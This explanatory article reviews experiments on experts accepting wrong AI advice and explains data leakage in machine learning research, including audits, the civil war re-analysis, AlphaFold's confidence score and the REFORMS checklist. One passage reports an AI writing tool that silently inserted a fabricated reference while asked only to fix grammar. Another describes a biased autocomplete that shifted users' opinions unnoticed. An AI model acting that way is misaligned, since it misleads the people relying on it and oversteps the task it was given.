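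However, the evidence for deference in the second condition is weak. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI went first. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for other differences between participants, the increase was about 12 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Among physicians who saw only a prediction, the order made no difference. Among lay people, the average deferential share was higher when the AI went first for every kind of help, by 8.4 points overall, but this was not statistically significant either. These comparisons also use the same definition of "deferential", which counts some people who ignored the AI.

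Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's advice did not significantly change their final accuracy. In the final round, the two conditions differed by less than one point among lay people and by about two points among physicians. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had answered first could see the advice in that round and the others could not.

According to the preprint's abstract, showing AI suggestions first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This takes little effort and may preserve an independent opinion, but their results do not show that it makes the final diagnosis more accurate.

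### What wrong advice cost each group

The experiments measured losses from wrong advice against different baselines, so the losses in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows. All figures are in percentage points.

| Study | Less expert group | More expert group | Cost to less expert | Cost to more expert | Measured against | Same task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Physicians from other specialties | Radiologists | Wrong advice misled physicians | Wrong advice misled physicians | – | Yes |
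| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced mammogram readers | Very experienced readers | 59.9 | 36.8 | Right advice | Yes |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | Inexperienced readers | Very experienced readers | 40.0 (fewer harmless scans rated unremarkable) | 0 | No AI | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, public and physicians | Lay people | Primary care physicians | 14.6 to 21.1, depending on the explanation | 0 to 2.1, with at most about 11.5 to lose | Own first answer | No |
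| Xu and colleagues, students and physicians | Medical students | Primary care physicians | "Deferential" 6.7 points more often than physicians | 0 to 2.1 | Own first answer (physicians' accuracy) | Yes |

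## Why experts also accept AI errors

Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at Columbia University's School of Nursing, leads a team that develops AI applications for healthcare, so he has expertise in both his domain and AI. He routinely used an AI tool to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers. A few weeks after he submitted one, the journal asked about a reference that turned out not to exist. The tool had inserted it without alerting him. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Fortune (2026), using the common term for things a language model makes up.

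Topaz could presumably have spotted the fake if he had checked each of his references, but he had asked for help with grammar, and the error was elsewhere. Expertise only helps people who look at the part of the output that is wrong, recognise the mistake and act on it. Experimenters have found that professionals can fail to recognise or correct a mistake even when they are looking at it.

### A wrong mark with the answers beside it

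Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 Greek teachers on an error that was very easy to find. Each teacher saw a student's exercise from their own subject, a list stating which of the five answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The 5 was too harsh for some exercises (four right answers, deserving 8) and too lenient for the others (one right answer, deserving 2). The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. They then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

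| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 for work worth 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 for work worth 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label (the adjusted difference of 0.30 divided by 1.38). The raw averages differed by only 0.20, or about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The confidence interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a further analysis that pooled the two scenarios did find a significant difference between them.

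Most of the teachers' error was unrelated to the AI label. A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been three marks off. On average, the teachers' marks were about 1.5 away from the fair mark when the suggestion was harsh and more than 1.5 away when it was lenient, regardless of who had supposedly suggested it. Goulas and colleagues say that the teachers were anchoring on the suggested mark. But no group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how much of the error came from the 5. Some of the generosity towards weak students may have been deliberate. In their comments, teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade.

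Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, has an explanation for why the direction mattered. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," she says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect itself. The teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying that decision. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the ratings. It requires the AI label to have raised teachers' opinion of the grader when the mark was harsh, but they rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm in both scenarios.

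The AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated themselves as good with technology. It had no significant effect among older teachers, science teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less confident with technology. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning". However, a significant result in one group and not in another does not prove that the groups differ, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Confidence with technology is not the same as AI expertise. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

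The teachers had little at stake, since the researchers donated €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, and half of the participants finished within about seven minutes. The same researchers have registered a follow-up, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

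The Greek experiment recorded only the teachers' final marks, so a teacher who left a wrong mark in place might have missed the error or seen it and chosen not to correct it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded these two steps separately. The paper's AI system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with university degrees and teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten such qualities. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

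Dong and colleagues had replaced some of EduPanel's scores with false ones at least two points away from the originals. They told the raters to verify the scores because the assistant could be wrong, but did not tell them about the false ones. An error counted as caught if the rater's agreement with the score was 1 or 2 out of 5. Across 26 planted errors, the raters caught 44%, and they objected to 10% of the scores that were right. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They caught 51% of the false scores that were too high and 40% of those that were too low. That fits the Greek teachers' tolerance of harsh AI marks, though with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.

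These raters could therefore judge the AI's scores, but imperfectly. They did not object to 56% of the wrong scores, though they gave some of these a neutral 3, and they objected to 10% of the right ones. Whether these rates are good enough depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 10 scores in 100 were wrong, the raters would object to about four of those and to nine of the 90 right ones, so about two in three of their objections would be mistaken. A rater who knows that her objections are wrong this often has a reason not to act on them.

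The raters changed 21% of their own scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. But the raters had already scored the videos themselves, so keeping their own score was sensible if they thought the AI was wrong. Only 17% of the changes they made in response to planted errors moved toward the false score, or about 11 of 312 ratings. So most of the errors they missed did no harm to their scores.

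The danger is greater when the AI's output is the finished product. If the AI has written a paragraph of a grant application and the scientist has no version of her own, any error she suspects but does not correct stays in the application.

Where the AI was right, all the revisions fell on about 15 of the 80 scores, and nearly every rater changed their answer on those scores. Twelve people working separately would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the revision rates need confirming.

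### Predictions that reversed nurses' judgement

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University test people and AI systems together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, a method they call joint activity testing. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Depending on the condition, they had no AI help, a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

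The researchers scored participants on how well their concern distinguished emergencies from other cases. The researchers' own account, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), reports that participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading.

Losses on a measure like this can exceed 100% because people's judgement can reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a difference of 3. A 60% improvement would widen the difference to 4.8. A 120% loss would turn it into −0.6, meaning the nurses would worry more about the safe patients than about the emergencies.

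Misleading predictions also led participants to misjudge cases they could have judged correctly on their own. When the researchers paired misleading predictions with cases that were hard for the algorithm but easy for nurses working without it, participants consistently got the cases wrong. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, by contrast, had low accuracy even without misleading predictions.

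The evidence against a wrong prediction was often on the screen, as it was for the Greek teachers. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the annotations did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect the annotations had.

AI Frontiers presents these results as evidence about human experts, but only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed nurses. The rest were students, mostly undergraduates. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but 12 nurses are too few to show how much a nursing qualification protects against accepting AI errors. The study also varied the kind of AI help but not the time available. A nurse with several alarms going off would probably check a prediction less carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

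### Influence with no error to reject

In all of these experiments, the AI gave a definite answer that someone could mark wrong. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026), an essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter, discusses influence that is harder to see. A senior neuroscientist in the essay asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence, because her "mind is active". Requarth agrees that she can probably tell when a suggestion gets the science wrong. But AI feedback also affects which problems in a proposal seem important, so she could reject every suggestion and still end up working on a different question from the one she started with.

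The most relevant experiment he describes appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote essays on contentious issues, such as the death penalty, with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and most did not notice. Warning them before they wrote or telling them about the bias afterwards made no difference. Most described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced.

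Warnings also failed in a 1997 experiment in which B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had people play a guessing game with a computer that praised them. The researchers repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played. Compared with players who got neutral feedback, those players still felt better about themselves and rated the computer as more competent.

None of these participants were working in their area of expertise, and an opinion on the death penalty is not an error that an expert could detect. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a biologist would accept a false statement about zebrafish. They are more relevant to decisions such as which of three hypotheses to pursue or how to present a grant proposal, where there is no answer to check against.

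Requarth's best evidence on expertise itself comes from an experiment with estate agents that didn't involve AI. The agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, valued properties after seeing listings whose prices the researchers had manipulated. The listed price influenced them as much as it influenced undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement. If scientists are similar, they will give misleading answers when asked whether AI has influenced them, and the experienced ones will be more misleading.

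### Why it happens

One likely reason experts accept AI errors is that checking takes time. Axios reports in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) that double-checking AI outputs can use up the hours the tools save. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This is a sensible way to save time if confident predictions are usually right, but it means people check confident errors least carefully.

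The effort of checking cannot be the whole explanation, since the Greek teachers only had to count the right answers on a list. Morey and colleagues also say that lack of effort does not explain their results. They believe the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, but that is an inference from the ratings.

**Anchoring** is well established outside AI. Besides the estate agents, Requarth describes German legal professionals who rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence and were influenced by the number. It is less clear how much people defer to AI because they see its answer first. EduPanel's raters committed to their own scores before seeing the AI's and rarely moved towards the false ones. This fits anchoring, but no group saw the AI's scores first. Xu and colleagues did vary the order and found no significant effect on final accuracy.

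Less is known about **errors of omission**, in which the AI leaves out something that matters. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* describes errors that leave no obvious trace, so nothing prompts the user to review them. Requarth cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. A plausible reason is that they assumed unmarked areas were clear, but the result does not establish this, and it comes from only six readers. If a literature summary left out the one paper that contradicts a scientist's hypothesis, she would find no false sentence to object to. The experiments with teachers and raters did not test omissions, because every planted error was a visible score.

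**Misplaced confidence** is the hardest cause to establish. A scientist who is used to being right about zebrafish may feel just as sure when she reads about ion channels, but no experiment described here measured whether confidence carries over between fields. One suggestive case comes from EduPanel, where raters judged a biology video that wrongly placed the copying of DNA in an early stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. DNA is copied before meiosis begins. All 12 raters, who were experienced teachers but not necessarily of biology, accepted the explanation as essentially correct before they saw EduPanel's comments, and one remarked on lacking the knowledge to judge it. The AI's comments did flag the mistake.

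Confidence in one's own judgement can also lead people to reject good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that their fact-checkers gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because the fact-checkers overestimated the accuracy of their own information, as one of the researchers explained to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Accepting bad advice may have more to do with overestimating one's ability to notice mistakes. In an experiment that Requarth describes, people answered law school admission questions with ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

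Experts can also become more convinced of an error they already half believe when an AI makes the same error, because they count the same evidence twice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as statistically independent. Suppose a smudge on an X-ray looks like a tumour to both the radiologist and the AI. If she counts the AI's agreement as separate evidence, she will become more certain, although both conclusions come from the same smudge. Goldman similarly argued that followers who only repeat an expert's verdict add no independent evidence.

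### Partial protection

Expertise may still reduce how many AI errors people accept. These experiments show that professionals and trainees accept some errors, but not whether less expert people would accept more. The Greek experiment had no group of non-teachers, EduPanel had no untrained raters, and nearly all the participants in the nursing study were students.

In experiments that compared people with more and less expertise, the experts mostly did better, as in the mammogram, brain-scan and West Point studies. The main exception is the study of estate agents, where a price misled the experts and no AI was involved.

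Breakthrough Journal argues that automation bias in experts is "somewhat bounded" because they keep the skills needed to detect errors. A physician can usually tell when a recommendation makes no clinical sense. EduPanel's results support a limited version of this claim, since raters caught the largest errors nearly twice as often as the smallest. Expertise is therefore likely to protect scientists less against slightly wrong answers than against absurd ones, and slightly wrong answers may be the more common kind as models improve.

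Experts who miss some AI errors can still benefit from AI. After EduPanel's raters saw its genuine scores, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But Dong and colleagues had consulted the AI's comments when they decided the correct scores. When they used the raters' own consensus as the correct scores, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. Raters might also have improved simply by scoring the videos a second time, since no group rescored them without AI. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' study, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Telling experts to be more suspicious could lead them to give AI even less weight.

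Public cases cannot show how much expertise protects people from accepting AI errors. Courts have recently issued around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter about AI errors, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. But the count includes cases in which people represented themselves, and nobody records the fake citations that lawyers notice and delete before filing. Topaz's fabricated reference became known because someone at the journal checked it.

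A second expert's check helps only if she catches errors the first one missed. If two raters like EduPanel's each miss 56% of errors, independently of each other, both will miss about 31%. But people with similar training tend to have similar gaps in their knowledge, and all 12 raters missed the mistake about meiosis.

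## Machine learning models used by scientists without machine learning training

In the experiments with radiologists, teachers and nurses, the experts were looking at the answer that contained the error. A scientist who uses a machine learning model in her own field can also judge its answers, but she first has to decide whether the model is any good, usually from its published accuracy. If the developers tested the model badly, that figure is wrong, and she cannot see this directly from her knowledge of the subject. The best-documented testing fault is leakage, which the zebrafish biologist could not rule out for the ion channel model.

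### How a useless model can score 90%

Suppose a neurologist has brain scans from 100 patients, 50 with Alzheimer's disease and 50 without. Each patient had two scans, so there are 200. A colleague trains a model to tell the two groups apart:

1. He shuffles the 200 scans and sets 40 aside at random as a test set.
2. He trains the model on the other 160, giving it the right diagnosis for each.
3. He runs the model on the 40 test scans and counts how many it gets right.

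The mistake is in the first step. For each test scan, the chance that the same patient's other scan is among the 160 training scans is 160/199, or about 80%. About 32 of the 40 test scans therefore come from patients whose other scan was used in training, labelled with the diagnosis. Two scans of one person show the same skull shape and perhaps the same position in the scanner. A model can learn these features more easily than the faint signs of early disease, and they predict the diagnosis just as well on the training scans.

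If the model has learned only to recognise individual patients, it gets the 32 test scans from patients who are also in the training set right and guesses on the other eight, for a score of 36 out of 40, or 90%. On new patients it would be right half the time. The colleague would have found this out if he had split the data by patient instead of by scan, with both scans of 80 patients in the training set and both scans of the other 20 in the test set.

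The random split also hides most of the difference between useless models and useful ones. A model that recognised people but had also learned enough about the disease to be right for 65% of new patients would score about 93%. That is three points above a model that had learned only to recognise people, although the real difference between them is 15 points.

Models can recognise individual people in practice. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers trained models on recordings of children's movements, with recordings from each child in both the training and test sets, and the models identified the individual children perfectly. The researchers then reassigned the diagnoses at random, keeping all of one child's recordings under the same label. The models still scored above chance, even though the new labels held no information about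 autism.

The clearest way to measure the effect is to split the same data both ways. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) did this with brain images in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) did it with voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*.

| Task | Measure | Records split at random | Each person on one side only |
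|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease from brain images (Yagis and colleagues) | Accuracy | 94% | 66% |
| Parkinson's disease from voice (Datta and Miranda Soberanis) | AUC | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| Severity of Parkinson's from voice (Datta and Miranda Soberanis) | R² | 0.105 | −0.037 |

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. R² is the share of variation between cases that the model explains, and a negative value means the model did worse than predicting the average for everyone. Once the researchers separated the people properly, the voice model could still detect Parkinson's to some extent, but the severity model had no predictive ability.

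### Kapoor and Narayanan's count

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, tried to find out how many published papers have this kind of problem. They could not search for papers with leakage directly, because each field has its own words for the error. Instead they looked for reviews in which researchers had documented such errors in their own field. They found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers, and leakage appeared in every review.

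They distinguish eight types:

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No test set | The developers test the model on the data they trained it on |
| Joint pre-processing | They fill gaps or rebalance the data before setting the test cases aside |
| Joint feature selection | They use all the cases, including the test cases, to choose which measurements the model sees |
| Duplicates | The same case is in both sets |
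| Illegitimate features | The model uses information that gives the answer away, such as blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | The model learns from data recorded later than the events it has to predict |
| Non-independence | Related cases, such as scans of one patient or proteins of one family, are in both sets |
| Sampling bias | The test cases are unrepresentative, for instance because the researchers left out borderline cases of autism |

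Joint feature selection, which chooses measurements using the test cases as well as the training cases, can do more damage than the shared patients did. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also had blood samples from 59 people, with 22,277 measurements of gene activity for each. With so few people, many measurements will differ between patients and healthy people by chance. If a researcher uses all 59 people to pick the measurements that differ most, some will be picked because of chance differences in the test cases. Doing this raised the AUC from 0.711 to 0.998. Picking measurements without using the diagnoses made no difference.

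Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the page where Kapoor and Narayanan keep their tally, lists 648 papers affected by leakage in 30 fields. They last updated the table in May 2024, so the count is more than two years old, but Roth (2026) still gives it in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*. Kapoor and Narayanan regard it as a large underestimate because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

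The count of papers with leakage is not an error rate, because some of the reviews covered only papers that had the problem, and fields that look hard for errors (mostly medical ones) find more of them. The count also treats all leakage alike, so a paper's inclusion does not by itself mean that its conclusion is wrong. Roth ran leaky and clean versions of the same analysis on 2,047 datasets and found that some textbook errors, such as rescaling all the data together before splitting it, changed the AUC by 0.005 at most. Trying several models on the test data and reporting the best one raised it by 0.04 on average, and copies of test cases in the training data could raise it by more than 0.07. Roth's datasets were tables with mostly unrelated rows, so these figures are weak evidence about scans.

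### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on civil war to see whether the conclusions did change. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, to study why civil wars break out. Several newer papers claimed that complex machine learning models predicted these wars far better.

Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading journals.

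One of the four teams had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others had incorrectly reused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and the fourth had given its model variables that stood in for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other paper, their AUC advantage over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

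This is one small literature, and Kapoor and Narayanan could examine only papers whose authors had shared everything, so the others may be better or worse. But the pattern seems unlikely to be an accident. Leakage favours complex models, which can fit irrelevant details more closely, and a paper that reports a large improvement is probably easier to publish in a leading journal than one that reports none.

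### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies and sorted them by how likely leakage was. The 27 low-risk studies had confirmed that no person's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and their accuracy averaged 78.5%. Accuracy averaged 91.3% in the 11 studies whose descriptions were unclear and 97.1% in the six high-risk studies. The studies differed in their patients and methods, so leakage may not explain the whole gap, but the comparison by Yagis and colleagues shows that it can produce a gap that large.

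Young and colleagues also report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, though the first figure comes from only three studies. Practice has probably improved, but not everywhere. In *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026), a review of models that analyze dental X-rays, only four of 16 publications confirmed that they had split their data by patient.

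In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited the public collections of brain scans that researchers commonly use to train and test tumour detectors. In the most popular one, 28.8% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set. Among the test images that they could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who also had images in the training set. Yet removing the copies from the test set lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

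Vangala and colleagues warn against taking this as good news. Removing the copies left other images of the same patients in the collection. The collection also combines several sources, some of which supplied mostly tumours and others mostly healthy brains, so a model can score well by learning where an image came from. To test how much the source could help, they trained a simple program on file size, image dimensions and similar properties, but not the image itself. It separated tumours from healthy brains with 95.9% accuracy (averaged over the two groups), about as well as some of the neural networks. The networks weren't given these file properties, so this doesn't prove that they used the source, but it does make a high score on this collection poor evidence that a model can recognise a tumour.

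### Why a domain expert misses it

In the example with 200 scans, the neurologist could compare the model's answers on the 40 test scans with her own. She would agree with nearly all of them, because nearly all of them are right, and her expertise would make her more confident in a model that fails on new patients. The error is in how her colleague split the scans between training and testing, which she probably did not see and had no reason to ask about. Papers and colleagues also tell her to look at the model's test accuracy, which is 90% here.

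Other readers are not much better at spotting these errors. Peer reviewers rarely examine code, and according to Princeton University's page, nobody could have found the civil war errors by reading the papers. A cancer paper published in Nature in 2020 had over 600 citations before anyone discovered the leakage, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

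Scientists also look for errors selectively. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post by Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as Normal Technology, describes researchers who assume they have made a mistake when a model does badly and keep adjusting it, but accept the result when it does well. Mistakes that raise the score therefore go into the paper. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's impression, not a measurement, but it would account for the four civil war papers.

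Domain expertise is more useful once a model makes claims about cases outside its test set. *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a model, published in *Nature Communications*, that predicted what enzymes do. The microbiologist de Crécy-Lagard found hundreds of errors in its results. Of the supposedly novel enzymes, 135 were already in UniProt, a public database of proteins. The model had also assigned one enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli* the job of making mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not make. She could see that this was absurd because she knew about mycothiol, without needing to know how the model worked. The journal's reviewers had evidently let the error through, and she needed several attempts to publish the correction.

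### Warning signs that need no AI expertise

**The accuracy is too high for the problem.** Young and colleagues put the accuracy of ordinary clinical assessment for Alzheimer's disease at 70–85%, so a model that scores 98% should make a neurologist suspicious. She can often work out the highest score to expect. If 10% of the diagnoses in the dataset are wrong, and the errors follow no pattern, a perfect model would agree with the dataset only about 90% of the time. A higher score suggests that the model has had access to the labels, including the wrong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the civil war figures, an AUC well above 0.9, "should sound facially impossible". But this sign reveals only gross errors, and the 0.892 for Parkinson's disease would not have alarmed anyone.

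**There is no comparison with a simple method.** For civil wars, the simple method was logistic regression, which also needed to be run without errors. The comparison should also be fair, unlike those with weak baselines in fluid dynamics. A domain scientist can suggest comparisons a developer might not think of, such as predicting the diagnosis from the patient's age or the hospital that made the scan. If that does nearly as well as the model, the model may have learned little about the disease.

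Scientists often test a model on data from the same source as its training data. Only seven of the 44 Alzheimer's studies tested their models on an independent dataset, and none of the six high-risk ones did. Even a second dataset may overlap with the first. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of one brain scan collection was also in another, although researchers had used the two as separate datasets. A scientist who starts from a model that someone else trained can also end up testing it on data it was trained on. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that the training data of public models for reading tissue slides overlapped heavily with the benchmarks used to test them.

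She can also ask the developers whether all the data from each patient stayed on the same side of the split. For other subjects, she has to work out what corresponds to a patient. The zebrafish biologist would ask about embryos from the same parents, and the question for the ion channel model would be about mutations in closely related channels. Nobody has measured how many papers with data leakage these signs would identify, or how many sound papers they would wrongly flag.

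### What AlphaFold's confidence score means

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Its results in 2020 were surprisingly good, but biologists had reason to believe them because its developers had entered it in a blind competition. The organisers gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes other laboratories had worked out but not yet published, so the answers could not have leaked. A biologist can look for this kind of test without knowing anything about neural networks.

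AlphaFold also gives each amino acid, one of the units that make up a protein, a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT, for "predicted local distance difference test". The test itself compares a predicted shape with the real one. For each amino acid, it takes the distances to its neighbours (those within 15 ångströms, or 1.5 millionths of a millimetre), finds the share that the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four shares. If an amino acid has 20 neighbours, and the prediction gets 10, 15, 18 and 19 of the distances right to within these limits, it scores (50 + 75 + 90 + 95)/4 = 77.5.

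The "p" in pLDDT stands for "predicted". AlphaFold has no known shape to compare with when it predicts a new protein, so it estimates the accuracy score it would get, which it learned to do on proteins with known shapes. Biologists usually treat a pLDDT above 90 as very reliable, 70 to 90 as good for the path of the protein chain, and below 50 as a sign that the stretch may have no fixed shape. They can use the score to decide which parts of a predicted shape to ignore.

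AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, only concerns local shape. Two halves of a protein can each have a pLDDT of 95 and still be in the wrong position relative to each other. AlphaFold reports its uncertainty about relative position separately. Ion channels open and close, and a zebrafish biologist can't tell from a high pLDDT which state the prediction shows, or whether the other one matters more for her question.

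She could make a worse mistake with her mutation. If she enters the mutated sequence, AlphaFold will probably return almost the same shape as before, perhaps with a pLDDT of 93, and she may conclude that the mutation is harmless. But the developers did not design AlphaFold to predict what a mutation does, and a channel can keep its shape and still stop conducting. The pLDDT measures confidence in the predicted positions of the atoms, unlike the 0.93 her collaborator sent, which was about whether the channel works.

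The reliability of any model's confidence score also depends on the quality of the tests used to check it. The model that recognises patients could give high confidence scores to the 32 twins and low scores to the other eight scans, and its developers would find that its confidence closely matched its accuracy. Neither figure would be a guide to how the model performs on new patients.

### Do mixed teams test their models better?

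In 2020, Maria Littmann, Katharina Selig and colleagues examined whether research is more valid when scientists without machine learning training work with people who have it. They chose 250 articles published between 2011 and 2016 that applied machine learning to biology or medicine, and two people read each one independently. They also classed the 1,918 authors by background as computational scientists, biologists or physicians. In 73% of the articles, the authors came from at least two of these groups.

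They judged validity by six indicators: whether the authors evaluated the model computationally, used more than one measure of performance, used an additional test set, confirmed the results by experiment, shared their data, and shared their programs.

| What the article reported | Only computational authors | Only biologists or physicians | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational evaluation or independent test | 80% | 41% | 67% |
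| Confirmation by experiment | 16% | 55% | 43% |

Of the articles without a computational author, 34% reported no evaluation, compared with 19% of all articles, and 21% compared their method with others, against 52% overall. Only 12% of the 250 articles had no computational author, so the percentages for this group are based on about 30 articles.

Littmann and colleagues conclude that collaboration increased validity, but the table supports a weaker claim. Mixed teams evaluated their models more often than biologists and physicians working alone, but less often than computational scientists working alone. They did more experiments than the computational scientists, but fewer than the biologists and physicians.

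The design also cannot show that collaboration caused the difference, because teams choose their members and projects. Physicians who use machine learning for a minor part of a clinical study may see no need for a computational scientist or much testing. Computational journals may require evaluation regardless of who the authors are. Well-funded laboratories can afford both collaborators and experiments. Littmann and colleagues acknowledge that some teams had statisticians who were not listed as authors.

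A more basic problem is that the indicators record whether a team tested its model, not whether the test was sound. The colleague who split 200 scans at random did test his model, and his paper would have counted as more valid as a result. The study therefore provides evidence that teams with computational co-authors are more likely to test their models, but almost no evidence about leakage.

Articles with computational evaluation tended to appear in journals that other researchers cite less often, as measured by impact factor (a correlation of −0.31). Judging a paper by its journal can therefore be misleading.

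### Who can check what

*A review of machine learning methods for cancer characterization from microbiome data* proposes a sensible division of work, in which people with computer science training guard against leakage, biologists check that the model's decisions make biological sense, and clinicians make sure it suits their patients. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, shows the kind of problem the second check can find. When the researchers highlighted the parts of the images that had most influenced the model's worst mistakes, these were always structures around the heart, which a cardiologist could immediately recognize as a problem.

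The trouble is that some errors need two pieces of knowledge that sit in different heads:

| Error | What the domain scientist knows | What the machine learning specialist knows |
|---|---|---|
| Related cases on both sides of the split | Which samples come from the same person or family | Related cases have to stay together |
| A feature that gives the answer away | Doctors prescribe this drug only after the diagnosis | The model depends heavily on this column |
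| Batches | The laboratory processed the patients' samples before the controls' | A model can learn the batch instead of the disease |

In the first row, the neurologist knows that she scanned everybody twice, but not that this matters. Her colleague knows that repeat scans matter, but nothing in his folder of 200 images shows whose they are. Real datasets can also lack this kind of information. The public copies of the brain tumour scans came without patient identifiers, and Vangala and colleagues had to recover them by matching images to an earlier release. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found signs in the blood samples they analysed that researchers had recruited people in separate waves, although the data did not record this.

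Each collaborator may also assume that the other has checked. Before anyone splits the data, the domain scientist should explain what one row is, where it came from and which rows belong together, and the machine learning specialist should explain the planned split and which columns the model will use. This takes about an hour. No experiment has tested how many errors it would prevent, but it is far less trouble than a retraction.

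### The REFORMS checklist

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents reporting standards for studies that use machine learning, agreed on by 19 researchers from computer science, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences. Its 32 items cover eight kinds of pitfall, including leakage. Researchers can use the standards to plan a study, referees to review one, and journals to set requirements. Under the instructions from Princeton University, authors and referees decide which items are relevant.

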